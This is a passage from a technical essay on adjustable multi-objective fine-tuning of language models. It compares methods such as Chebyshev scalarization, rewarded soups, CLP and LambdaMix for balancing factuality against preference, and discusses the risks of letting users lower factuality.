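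| Precision and judge (main model) | 68.1 | 54.4 | **61.3** | **64.4** | 66.7 |

Neither of the other two models dominates the precision-only model, but it never has the highest weighted sum of precision and win rate, because no weighting lets it beat both of them. It beats the model trained on precision and detail (the "detail model" below) only if a point of win rate is worth more than 4.8/6.6, or 0.73, points of precision. It beats the main model only if a point of win rate is worth less than 1.6/10.9, or 0.15, points of precision.

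This doesn't prove that the true front has a dent. Each model comes from one training run, and Chen and colleagues give no error bars. Five of the six benchmarks total 1,347 prompts, so the choice of prompts probably shifts a win rate by only a point or two, but a second training run might shift it more. The training rewards also differed from the plotted metrics, and the precision-only run gave preference no weight. That run ended with lower precision than the detail model, so training clearly missed a more precise policy. An unsuccessful run would explain the model's position as well as a dent would.

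### Randomizing between models

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that weighted sums are fundamentally unsuitable for representing users' preferences because fronts may be concave. Its method fine-tunes models on answers selected from a fixed collection. If the best answers in the collection form a concave front, selecting those with the highest weighted total yields only answers at the two ends. The method therefore represents a preference as a direction, using a line from the point that combines the best score on each reward towards a compromise point. For equal preferences, the compromise point lies halfway between the worst and best scores. The model is then trained on the high-quality answers nearest the line.

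This objection concerns the scores of individual answers. Developers usually plot averages over many answers, and they can fill a dent in the averages by choosing between models at random. Suppose a developer sends a random quarter of requests to the detail model and the rest to the main model. The averages are

$$0.25 \times 74.5 + 0.75 \times 68.1 = 69.7, \qquad 0.25 \times 36.9 + 0.75 \times 54.4 = 50.0.$$

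The mixture matches the precision-only model on precision and beats its win rate by 6.5 points, without further training. Changing the mixing proportions gives the other points on the straight line between the two models. If developers can mix any two policies in this way, the set of achievable averages is convex.

A single policy can do the same, in principle, by giving each answer the weighted average of its probabilities under the two models. This still works with a KL penalty, because the mixture's divergence is never larger than the weighted average of the two models' divergences. *Panacea* (2024) uses convexity to argue that weighted sums can recover the whole front for several common methods for fine-tuning language models. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It describes a policy by how often it takes each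 action in each situation, which makes the problem convex. Each weighting then has exactly one best policy, and every point on the front is best for some weighting.

These proofs assume that training can find the best possible policy. A network with limited capacity and a finite training run may miss it, as the precision-only run apparently did. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on weighted-sum labels missed large parts of the front even in toy problems with known solutions. In these problems, the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. In one problem, the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. For a fixed prompt, both are convex in $y$, so any weighted sum is highest only at $y=0$ or $y=1$. In the other, the rewards are $e^x+\sqrt{y}-y$ and $-\sin x-y^2$. Both are concave in $y$, so some weighted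 sum reaches every point on the front. A dent in the front could therefore explain a failure on the first problem but not on the second, where the training method is a likelier cause.

### When a user receives only one answer

Randomizing between two models improves the average over many requests, but each answer comes from only one of them, so a user who wants a compromise may never receive one.

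Lowering the third answer's scores in Wang and colleagues' three-answer example shows the problem. Let the first answer score 1 on factuality and 0 on preference, the second 0 and 1, and the third 0.4 on both. Suppose the starting model gives all three equal probability, both weights are 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.05. The weighted totals are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the best policy produces each of the first two answers about 47 percent of the time and the third about 6 percent.

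Averaged over many requests, this mixture policy scores 0.49 on both rewards, which looks balanced on a plot and is better than 0.4. But 94 percent of users get an answer that fails completely on one of the two. A patient who asks once about a medicine has almost an even chance of getting a pleasant answer with nothing right in it, and may well prefer a mediocre answer that is somewhat pleasant and somewhat accurate.

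The reply from randomizing therefore holds if a developer cares only about average scores. It fails if the value of an answer depends on how its two scores combine, as in the earlier case of a wrong dose in a well-written answer. A person who asks hundreds of low-stakes questions might accept the mixture, since good and bad answers would roughly even out.

### Chebyshev scalarization

The standard way to reach points in a dent is *Chebyshev scalarization*, also spelled Tchebycheff. It starts from an *ideal point*, which combines the best value of each score even if no single answer achieves both. With $z_f$ and $z_p$ for those values, it chooses the outcome that minimizes the larger of the two weighted shortfalls:

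$$\max\big\{\,w_f\,(z_f-f),\; w_p\,(z_p-p)\,\big\}.$$

Outcomes with the same value now lie on an L-shaped line, whose corner can reach into a dent. For the three finished models, the ideal point is a precision of 74.5 and a win rate of 54.4. With a weight of 1 on precision and 0.4 on win rate, the shortfalls are:

| Training reward | Precision shortfall | Weighted win-rate shortfall | Larger of the two |
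|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detail | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Precision only | 4.8 | 4.4 | **4.8** |
| Precision and judge | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |

The rule selects the precision-only model, and it does so for any relative weight on win rate between about 0.27 and 0.59.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026), which credits the method to a 1976 paper by Bowman, places it in the same family as the weighted sum. One way to write the family is to minimize

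$$\Big(\big(w_f(z_f-f)\big)^q+\big(w_p(z_p-p)\big)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$, this picks the same outcome as the weighted sum. As $q$ grows, the larger shortfall counts for more, and in the limit only the larger one counts. At $q=2$, which gives the ordinary Euclidean distance to the ideal point, the precision-only model is already chosen when win rate has a relative weight of 0.37.

To help a user who receives one answer, a developer has to apply the rule to each answer before averaging. Applying it to averages would select an even mixture of the detail and main models, whose larger shortfall is only 3.5. In the example with three answers, if the ideal point is 1 on both scores and the weights are 0.5, the answers have shortfalls of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. If the reward is minus the shortfall and $\beta$ is still 0.05, the best policy produces the compromise answer 96 percent of the time.

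The method needs an ideal point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, notes that this point isn't readily available and has to be estimated, and that the estimate changes during training. This is a bigger problem for a reward model's unbounded score than for precision. Another difficulty, according to *GaussianPSL*, is that each Pareto-optimal solution can be reached with some weighting, but nobody knows in advance which one.

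*A Framework for Controllable Multi-objective Learning with Annealed Stein Variational Hypernetworks* (2025) points out that the maximum also has a kink where the two shortfalls are equal, which can hinder gradient-based training. A smoothed version of the maximum performed most robustly in *GraphAllocBench*'s tests on strongly dented fronts. The kink should matter less if GRPO uses the rule as a reward for each answer, because GRPO needs only the reward's value, not its slope. A more serious problem for factuality is that an answer gets no credit for improving its better score. If poor writing causes the larger shortfall, correcting a wrong dose doesn't raise the reward.

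### Hypervolume

Researchers often summarize a front in one number, the *hypervolume*. With two scores, it is the area of the region between a chosen reference point and the front, meaning all outcomes that are better than the reference point and no better than some model on the front. For the three models and a reference point of 60 percent precision and a 30 percent win rate, the region splits into three rectangles:

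| Range of precision | Width | Highest win rate above 30 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 68.1 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 197.6 |
| 68.1 to 69.7 | 1.6 | 13.5 | 21.6 |
| 69.7 to 74.5 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 33.1 |

The total is 252.4. Removing the precision-only model would lower it by 10.6, or about 4 percent, to 241.8. Allowing every random mixture of the other two models would raise the total to 297.8.

A larger hypervolume usually means a better set of models, and adding a dominated model never changes it. But its value depends on the reference point. Moving that point to zero on both scores raises the total to 3,951 and reduces the precision-only model's share to 0.3 percent. Hypervolume also doesn't show whether the models are spread along the front or crowded together.

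### Choosing weights that spread the outcomes

Evenly spaced weights often produce outcomes that cluster together. For example, suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, one scoring 1 on factuality and 0 on preference, and the other the reverse. With a weight of $w$ on factuality, $1-w$ on preference and $\beta=0.05$, the best policy writes the factual answer with probability $\sigma\big((2w-1)/0.05\big)$, which is also its average factuality score.

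| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced weights on factuality | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average factuality | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights that space the outcomes evenly | 0 | 0.465 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.535 | 1 |
| Average factuality | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Six runs at evenly spaced weights would find only the two ends of the Pareto front, because the whole middle comes from a narrow range of weights around 0.5. A weaker KL penalty would narrow that range further.

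Jiang and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. For a single prompt, and with the KL penalty included in both scores, the outcome moves along the front at the speed

$$v(w)=\frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}\;\mathrm{Var}(f-p),$$

where the variance is over the answers that the best policy writes at weight $w$. The outcome moves quickly where the policy divides its probability between answers with opposite strengths, and it barely moves where the policy almost always writes the same answer.

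*Optimistic linear support* uses the results so far to choose the next weights. It first trains a model for each objective alone, then trains one at the weighting where their totals tie, because a new model could improve most on the known ones there. If the new model has a higher total, it creates new ties with its neighbours, and the method tries the most promising one next. Suppose the first two runs had produced the detail and main models. They tie when a point of win rate is worth 0.37 points of precision, and at that rate the precision-only model has a lower total, so the method would discard it. The method looks for every model that is best under some weighted sum, but does not try to space them evenly.

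SURF, which Jiang and colleagues released in May 2026, aims for even spacing:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model at each for a short time.
2. Measure the distance between neighbouring outcomes on the plot and add up the distances to get the length of the front.
3. Estimate what fraction of that length lies below each weight.
4. Choose new weights that divide the length into equal parts, changing the estimate only partway each round so that noise doesn't move the weights too far.
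5. Continue training the existing models at the new weights and repeat.

They prove that the error in the estimated fractions shrinks to a floor, assuming, among other things, that the problem is convex when suitably formulated. Doubling the number of segments cuts that floor to about a quarter of its value.

They tested the method on three small control problems and one language model. In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent on a grid chooses between nearby treasures and more valuable ones that take longer to reach. In Fishwood, the agent chooses between fishing and collecting wood. In Mountain Car, it balances reaching the goal quickly against limiting its use of one of the car's controls. The gap ratio in the table is the longest distance between neighbouring outcomes divided by the shortest, so equal spacing gives 1. Hypervolumes can be compared only within a row.

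| Task | Measure | Even weights | Optimistic linear support | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | hypervolume (thousandths) | 1.83 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| | gap ratio | 17.2 | 26.9 | 1.45 |
| Fishwood | hypervolume (tenths) | 2.40 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| | gap ratio | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.12 |
| Mountain Car | hypervolume (thousands) | 0.89 | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| | gap ratio | 75.0 | 9.5 | 3.75 |
| Reddit summaries | hypervolume | 3.76 | – | 4.03 |
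| | gap ratio | 5.89 | – | 2.93 |

SURF spaced the outcomes more evenly in every task. Its hypervolume was roughly double that of even weights in Deep Sea Treasure but no different in Fishwood. Averaging the parameters of the two end models in Deep Sea Treasure also spaced the outcomes evenly, with a gap ratio of 1.04, but the resulting policies fell short of the front.

The Reddit test comes closest to combining a factuality score with a preference reward. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, to summarize posts, with one reward model for the quality of the summary and another for its faithfulness to the post. They trained models with each method at six reward weights, for the same number of passes. The hypervolume gain of 7 percent is modest. The gap ratio for SURF has a standard deviation of 5.35, larger than its mean, because one very short gap in a batch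 of 64 prompts can make the ratio huge. The standard deviations come from ten batches scored with the same trained models, so they don't measure how much retraining would change the result.

SURF can also use Chebyshev scalarization. On two artificial concave fronts, a weighted sum with 16 evenly spaced weights produced only the two endpoints, while Chebyshev scalarization with the same number of evenly spaced weights produced 16 different outcomes. Adjusting the Chebyshev weights then reduced the gap ratios from 1.66 and 1.86 to 1.00. On a curved front, whether the models are evenly spaced depends on the units of the plot, so unless the two scores are on a common scale, SURF would space the models mainly by the score with the wider range.

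### Fronts drawn in the training rewards

Jiang and colleagues plot the summarization front with the same two reward models that trained the policies. This can make the front look better than it would with independent scorers, because training raises a reward model's scores both through real improvement and through answers that the model overrates. With a separate scorer that has different weaknesses, the real improvement would still raise scores, but the overrated answers would raise them less.

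The exaggeration is probably greatest at the ends of the front. Training almost entirely on factuality gives the most reward for exploiting the verifier's mistakes, and training almost entirely on preference gives the most reward for exploiting the judge's. Suppose the front includes a factuality-heavy model that scores 0.90 on factuality and 0.30 on preference, and a balanced model that scores 0.80 and 0.50. If an independent verifier gives them factuality scores of 0.78 and 0.79, the balanced model is better on both measures, so the factuality-heavy model is no longer on the front.

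The three points from Chen and colleagues are more trustworthy in this respect, since different language models produced the rewards and the evaluation scores. The check is still only partly independent, because both verifiers follow the VeriScore procedure and use Google Search, so both may well misjudge the same claims. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training against one verification system risks biasing a model towards that system's quirks.

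Discarding dominated models adds bias, even with independent scorers. Suppose ten models are equally good, so their scores differ only through random measurement errors, and the errors in the two scores are unrelated. On average, about three of the ten would be undominated, and a plot of those three would look like a trade-off between factuality and preference. A developer can guard against this by picking the undominated models on one set of prompts and measuring them again on another.

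## Changing the balance after training

A front built from separate training runs has one model per point. Giving a patient, a student and a journalist different balances would take three runs and three stored models, and the next user might want something in between. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid a separate run for each balance. One is to train a specialist model for each reward and blend the specialists afterwards. The other is to train a single *conditioned policy*, which takes the desired reward weights as an input.

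### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, blended specialists by averaging their parameters, a method known as *parameter interpolation*. For a factuality score and a preference reward, it works as follows:

1. Make two copies of one pretrained model. Fine-tune one copy on the factuality score alone and the other on the preference reward alone, which gives parameters $\theta_f$ and $\theta_p$.
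2. Pick a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and average the two models parameter by parameter: $\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_f + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_p$.
3. Do this for several values of $\lambda$, score each averaged model on validation prompts, and keep the one with the highest total under the user's own weighting.

Averaging needs no further training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than either specialist. Two training runs, one for each reward, are therefore enough to cover the whole range of balances.

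A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good models could easily be a bad one. The method relies on *linear mode connectivity*, which Rame and colleagues state for every reward $R_k$ as

$$R_k\big(\lambda\,\theta_f + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_p\big) \;\ge\; \lambda\,R_k(\theta_f) + (1-\lambda)\,R_k(\theta_p).$$

The averaged model must score at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. Copies of the same pretrained model usually stay close enough during fine-tuning to meet this condition. It fails for networks trained from scratch.

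Connectivity alone doesn't put the averaged models on the Pareto front. Take a toy model with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the scores

$$f = 1-\frac{a^2+4b^2}{5}, \qquad p = 1-\frac{4(1-a)^2+(1-b)^2}{5}.$$

The factuality specialist has $a=b=0$ and scores 1 on factuality and 0 on preference. The preference specialist has $a=b=1$ and scores the reverse. Their average scores 0.75 on both, above the 0.5 that connectivity requires. Setting $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$ would score 0.84 on both, but no average can reach that point because every average has $a=b$. Factuality here depends mostly on $b$ and preference mostly on $a$, so the best compromise gives the two parameters different values. Rame and colleagues prove that averaging comes close to the front for similar quadratic rewards, provided the models stay near each other.

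They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, by training it to summarize news articles with one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. For comparison, they trained separate models on weighted sums of the two rewards. They report hypervolume in reverse, as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news, averaging scored 0.367 and the separate runs scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging was about 8 percent worse on news and 1 percent better on Reddit, but it needed only two training runs, while the comparison needed one for every weighting.

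### Mixing predictions token by token

Instead of averaging parameters, a developer can run both specialists and combine their predictions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give both models the same prompt and the same partial answer, then choose the next token $s$ with the highest value of

$$\pi_f(s)^{\,w}\;\pi_p(s)^{\,1-w},$$

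where $w$ is the reward weight on factuality. This is the same as averaging logits, which is exactly optimal only for whole answers and perfect specialists. Choosing one token at a time is an approximation, because the best next token may lead to a worse answer.

Suppose the next token completes the year in which a hospital was founded. The factuality specialist gives the correct year a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1, while the preference specialist gives them 0.2 and 0.5. With equal weights, the weighted products are 0.35 for the correct year and 0.22 for the wrong one. The mixture writes the correct year when the factuality weight is above about 0.34 and the wrong year when it is below, so a gradual change in the weight can abruptly change a stated fact.

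The specialists only need to share a set of tokens, so they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Using the specialists together takes more computation, because each one has to process every token. Wang and colleagues found that a similar method, which runs two models per token, took nearly twice as long as a single model. Holding several models also takes more memory, although storing each specialist as a small set of changes to a shared model reduces this.

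For the Reddit test, Shi and colleagues trained two specialists from Llama-2-7B, one for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the post, and tried eleven weightings of the two. Mixing the specialists' predictions generally gave better trade-offs than averaging their parameters or using separate training runs. In a test with three equally weighted rewards for an assistant, mixing predictions gave a total reward 12.8 percent higher than averaging parameters, but it balanced harmlessness and humour less well than separate runs did.

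The mixture's advantage over the separate runs is surprising, because those runs train directly for the target that the mixture approximates. The separate runs may have stopped short of their optimum. The mixture may also have moved further from the starting model, which can raise rewards while increasing the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure that distance, because their method picks the top token at every step and so doesn't define a distribution over answers. Instead, they print sample answers to show that the text stays close to the starting model's.

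### Compromises that no specialist writes

Blending works poorly when the best compromise is an answer that neither specialist tends to produce. Wang and colleagues show this with their three-answer example, in which the third answer scores 0.75 on both rewards. Without a KL penalty, each specialist always produces the answer its own reward scores highest, so no mixture of their probabilities can produce the third answer. Parameter averaging also failed to find the third answer when Wang and colleagues ran it on this problem.

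With a KL penalty, the blend of two perfect specialists would almost always write the third answer. But this depends on each specialist giving that answer the right probability, about 0.7 percent at $\beta=0.05$. Suppose training lowers this probability to one in a billion. Each specialist's objective drops by only 0.0003, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. The equal blend would then write the third answer about once in 90,000 attempts and otherwise pick one of the extremes.

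Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from mixing logits is at most the specialists' own error multiplied by a factor that depends on how much their answers overlap. This factor can grow without limit as the overlap shrinks. The answers of factuality and preference specialists could easily overlap very little. One specialist might learn to write three safe sentences and the other a long, confident essay. Both might then rarely produce a well-organized answer that leaves out the doubtful claims.

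### Training at every balance

Training at intermediate reward weights as well as at the ends avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues do this in Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which uses a new balance at every training step. The program draws a prompt and a random set of reward weights, builds the model for those weights, and lets it write an answer. It then scores the answer by summing the rewards with the same weights and updates the parameters.

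To build the model, CLP keeps one copy of certain parameters for each reward and shares the rest. With a factuality weight of $w$, the copied parameters are

$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta^{(f)} + (1-w)\,\theta^{(p)}.$$

This is the same average as in rewarded soups, but CLP trains the averaged model itself. An update at $w=0.7$ scales the change to the factuality copy by 0.7 and the change to the preference copy by 0.3, so both copies learn from the averaged model's answers. In the three-answer problem, this lets the policy find the third answer. CLP can also draw the KL strength at random during training and mix in the starting model's parameters accordingly, which lets a developer change the KL strength later.

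Wang and colleagues compared three versions: copying all the parameters, only the attention layers (which relate the tokens of a text to each other), or only the final layer. The attention version has a fifth of the full version's memory overhead. All three average the parameters once, before the model starts writing, so writing an answer takes no longer than with an ordinary model.

The main experiments used news summaries and a T5 model with only 220 million parameters. The factuality reward came from a natural language inference model, which estimates whether the article entails the summary. The other reward, for summary quality, came from a model trained on human comparisons. The two rewards conflict because the entailment reward tends to favour short summaries and the quality reward longer ones.

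The full and attention versions of CLP mostly Pareto-dominated rewarded soups between these two rewards. A model trained with the weights in its prompt did too, but changing the weights had little effect on its results. With 60 million parameters, its results all fell on a single point. They spread out much more at 770 million, which suggests that larger models follow written weights better. CLP's full and attention versions responded to the weights after 10,000 training steps, while the prompted model needed about 60,000. The version that copied only the final layer also responded poorly to the weights.

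CLP covers the whole range of weights but does less well at the ends. In a test with three rewards, rewarded soups beat CLP whenever one reward had all the weight, because the "average" is then just the model trained entirely on that reward. CLP did better at intermediate weights, and still did when Wang and colleagues moved to a policy with 3 billion parameters and reward models with 11 billion.

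They also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare summaries of 2,000 articles. Against rewarded soups, the win rate improved by 4.9 percent for the full version of CLP and 9.5 percent for the attention version. Against the prompted model, it improved by 11.6 and 16.5 percent. However, when the weights favoured factuality, Gemini judged which summary was more concise, not which was more accurate. The comparison therefore confirms that the weights change the style of the summaries, but doesn't show whether a higher factuality weight made them more accurate. A policy can also exploit an entailment reward. To prevent this in another experiment, Wang and colleagues added word overlap with a reference summary to the reward, with a 10 percent weight.

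### Writing the balance into the prompt

Putting the weights in the prompt adds no parameters, and some versions also avoid reinforcement learning. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores each answer in an existing collection with every reward model, standardizes the scores, and adds them to the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the language model to predict the answer from the question and the scores. After training, a user who requests high scores should get answers like those that scored highly.

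Few answers in an ordinary collection score well on every reward. In a second stage, the program therefore prompts the fine-tuned model for answers with scores near the Pareto front and measures their actual scores. It discards the answers that fall below a threshold on every reward, then trains the model on the rest together with good answers from the original collection.

Users specify weights rather than scores, so a formula converts one to the other. With two rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 0.5 gets its highest score in the training data as the request. A reward with a lower weight $w$ gets

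$$r_{\min} + 2w\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min}).$$

If both scores range from −2 to 2 and the factuality weight is 0.3, the target scores in the prompt are 0.4 for factuality and 2 for preference. With equal weights, both targets are 2.

On Reddit summaries, Yang and colleagues report better trade-offs between summary quality and faithfulness than rewarded soups or separate runs achieved. Their method used about 10 percent of the GPU hours of the separate runs.

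A requested combination of scores may be impossible, though. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to SteerLM, an earlier method that also puts scores in the prompt. Hardly any summary of *Romeo and Juliet* is both extremely helpful and only a few words long, so the model's response to a request for one is unpredictable. Factuality makes the problem worse, because requesting a top factuality score for a biography of an obscure person doesn't give the model facts it never learned. The model might instead imitate the style of answers that passed the fact check.

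Wang, Lin and colleagues replace the target in the prompt with a direction, a pair of numbers $(v_1, v_2)$ with $v_1^2+v_2^2=1$. The model should maximize $v_1 r_1 + v_2 r_2$. Some answer always scores highest on this sum, so the request can't be impossible. In each training round, they draw five directions per prompt, sample 16 answers for each direction, and fine-tune the model on the best of the 16.

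They applied this to Mistral-7B with rewards for helpfulness and verbosity, and each round took about 60 GPU hours. When scored with their own reward model, the resulting front dominated both SteerLM and a model trained on preference pairs in the ordinary way. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the method still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with the ordinary model. Their helpfulness reward averages ratings for truthfulness, honesty, following instructions and helpfulness, so a user can ask for shorter answers but can't ask specifically for truer ones.

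### One model for all weights in 2026

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the reward weights in the prompt, but train with PPO. Their objective has two parts, the usual weighted sum and a penalty for any mismatch between the average scores and the requested weights. The penalty applies once the mean squared difference between the two exceeds a threshold. A procedure based on MGDA balances the two parts at each step. He and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters at eleven weightings, using a single A6000, a workstation GPU. Their hypervolumes, where higher is better, were:

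| Rewards | New method | Scores in the prompt (*Rewards-in-Context*) | Separate runs | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | 14.18 | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.22 | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |

The separate runs covered only five weightings, which puts them at some disadvantage. Reward models produced all the scores. With the new method, the outcomes followed the order of the requested weights exactly, with a rank correlation of 1.00 on both pairs of rewards. Rewarded soups had already reached 1.00 and 0.96, so the new method improved the answers more than it improved control over the balance. The trained model also handled weights not used in training, although these all lay between the two extremes that were.

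The penalty could reduce accuracy if one of the rewards were a factuality score, because it pulls the average scores towards the requested weights from above as well as below. If a user sets factuality to 0.3 and the policy already achieves a precision of 0.8, the penalty favours *lowering* precision. The weighted sum favours raising it, and the balancing procedure favours steps that improve both, so precision might not fall all the way to 0.3. Still, a user who sets a low factuality weight presumably cares less about accuracy but doesn't want errors for their own sake.

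*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduces LambdaMix, which again averages parameters. LambdaMix leaves the base model unchanged and trains one adapter per objective. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model's layers. The requested weights determine how much of each adapter is added. During training, the same weights also multiply the rewards, as in CLP. Training uses GRPO, with each reward standardized within its group, and starts with equal weights before gradually widening the range of weights.

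Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. On Qwen3.5-9B, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874, compared with 0.776 for a model given the reward weights in its prompt. Changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness over a range of 1.93 points and its harmlessness over 1.98, while the prompted model's ranges were 0.30 and 0.38.

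The adapters also worked when programs could check both rewards directly. Qwen3.6-27B had to solve mathematics problems while following instructions about format, length or wording. As the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, accuracy climbed from 47.0 to 95.3 percent and compliance fell from 97.8 to 74.5 percent, without a reversal at any of the eleven settings. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a method that switches between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on both tasks.

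An experiment on Qwen3.5-9B shows why training at matching weights helps. When Karouzos and Aletras varied the adapter mixture during training but kept the reward weights equal, the range of helpfulness shrank from 1.93 to 0.12. When they varied the reward weights but kept the mixture equal, it was 0.14. The policy learned to respond to the setting only when the setting determined both the adapter mixture that generated the answers and the reward weights that scored them.

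They also counted what each approach needs for two objectives on that model:

| Approach | Training runs | Answers written in training | Stored extra parameters | Balances available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | any |
| Averaging two specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

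Conditioning through parameters looks more reliable than conditioning through the prompt. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came to the same conclusion in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, using a different kind of setting that controls how much a policy's worst answers count. The size of the advantage probably depends on the set-up. The method of He and colleagues far outperformed the alternatives in its original tests, but when Karouzos and Aletras adapted it to GRPO, it responded to the weights less than LambdaMix did.

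### From summaries to open-ended answers

None of the 2026 experiments on adjustable reward weights uses a factuality score. The older experiments that use one are mostly about summaries, which the reward model can compare with the source article or post. No experiment in this area has shown that changing a setting after training can adjust the factuality of open-ended answers that a verifier checks by search.

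A summarizer is given the facts in its source text, so if its factuality weight goes up, it can copy more closely and still write a full summary. But a model that answers from memory can only state facts it learned in training, so above a certain weight it has to leave claims out. At the highest weights, its answers might be very short or full of filler claims. A developer would need to report the level of detail at every setting and measure relevance separately to tell whether the setting controls accuracy.

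The effect of the setting also depends on the subject. For a well-known hospital, both specialists may get nearly every fact right, so changing the setting would change only the style. For an obscure person, the same change might remove half the false claims. An average over all prompts would hide this difference.

A setting that works on average may not work for an individual question. Karouzos and Aletras show three answers to a question about manipulative marketing. As the weight on harmlessness fell from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8. If factuality behaved the same way, a patient who raised the factuality setting could occasionally get a less accurate answer.

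The number of searches needed for training is an argument for conditioned policies. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the untrained model's answers averaged about 46 checkable claims. At one search per claim, a run with 32,000 answers would need about 1.5 million searches, and training five specialists, with 160,000 answers in total, would need 7.3 million. After training, all of these methods can generate answers without the verifier.

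### Letting users turn factuality down

If a developer did build a working control, perhaps users should not have its whole range. Everyone benefits from being able to ask for more accuracy, but letting users lower it is harder to defend.

Rame and colleagues argue for choosing the balance after training because otherwise engineers choose it in advance, where users can't see it. Wang, Lin and colleagues add that a single reward fits an average user and can be unfair to people with minority preferences. Both arguments are stronger because a weighted sum trades factuality against preference at the same rate for questions about films and medicines. The person asking often knows how much an error would matter. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz might accept a few doubtful claims for a livelier list, and can check the ones they use.

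Fiction is a fairly weak example of a reason to turn factuality down, because a novelist has little to gain from it. A verifier like VeriScore skips fictional statements, so the factuality score hardly distinguishes one story from another, and the choice between them already depends mostly on the preference reward. The people who would notice a difference are mostly those asking about the real world.

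These users can see that an answer has become livelier, but they usually can't see that it has become less accurate. If a student moves the setting towards preference and likes the result, that shows only that the preference reward works. To judge the trade-off, the student would need to know how many false claims came with the better style, and someone who needs to ask the question probably can't spot them.

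The numbers on such a control could also mislead. Suppose it gives factuality a weight of $w$ and a judge's verdict a weight of $1-w$, using Chen and colleagues' precision term. In an answer with 29 checkable claims, the settings would mean:

| Factuality setting | Exchange rate | Unsupported claims that a win offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.91 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
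| 0.50 | 1.00 | all 29 |

Chen and colleagues' main model corresponds to a setting of 0.91. At the midpoint, which sounds balanced, a win makes up for an answer in which every claim fails. If training standardizes each reward within its group, as LambdaMix does, the same setting can also trade one reward for the other at different rates on different prompts. A developer would do better to label the settings with measured results, such as the number of unsupported claims in a typical answer.

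Some of the risk falls on people who don't choose the setting. A company that builds a health app could choose a low factuality setting because its customers like the answers, and the customers might never learn that the setting exists. Someone writing propaganda would want text that is persuasive whether or not it is accurate. The method of Shi and colleagues also accepts negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. With −0.5 on factuality and 1.5 on preference, the mixture favours tokens to which the factuality specialist gives low probability. In the hospital example, the wrong founding year would be almost ten times as likely as the correct one, compared with 2.5 times at a factuality weight of zero.

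Restricting the control wouldn't prevent much deliberate deception, because a determined propagandist has other tools, including open models that anyone can fine-tune. A defender of full control can fairly point this out, but it doesn't address the risk to the student or the app's customers, who aren't trying to deceive anybody.

Limiting the range of settings addresses most of these concerns. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful output and restricting them where necessary, and Wang and colleagues call for vetting and adversarial testing of adjustable models. Their advice concerns harm in general, but it also suits factuality well. Liu, Wu and colleagues describe a method in which the developer fixes an interval in advance and users choose a level of caution within it. They point out that medical advice calls for more caution than creative writing. A developer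 could similarly let users raise factuality freely, allow small reductions for casual questions, and allow none in a medical product.

The limit holds only while the developer runs the model. If the developer publishes the specialists or adapters, anyone can combine them in any proportion. Before offering even a small reduction, a developer has to know how much it would lower precision. Chen and colleagues trained no model on the judge's verdict alone, so their results don't show how far precision would fall at the preference end.

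Many people who would turn factuality down probably want something else, such as a shorter answer, a warmer tone or fewer hedges. Separate controls for those qualities would serve them better, as long as the training for each one keeps the same weight on factuality.

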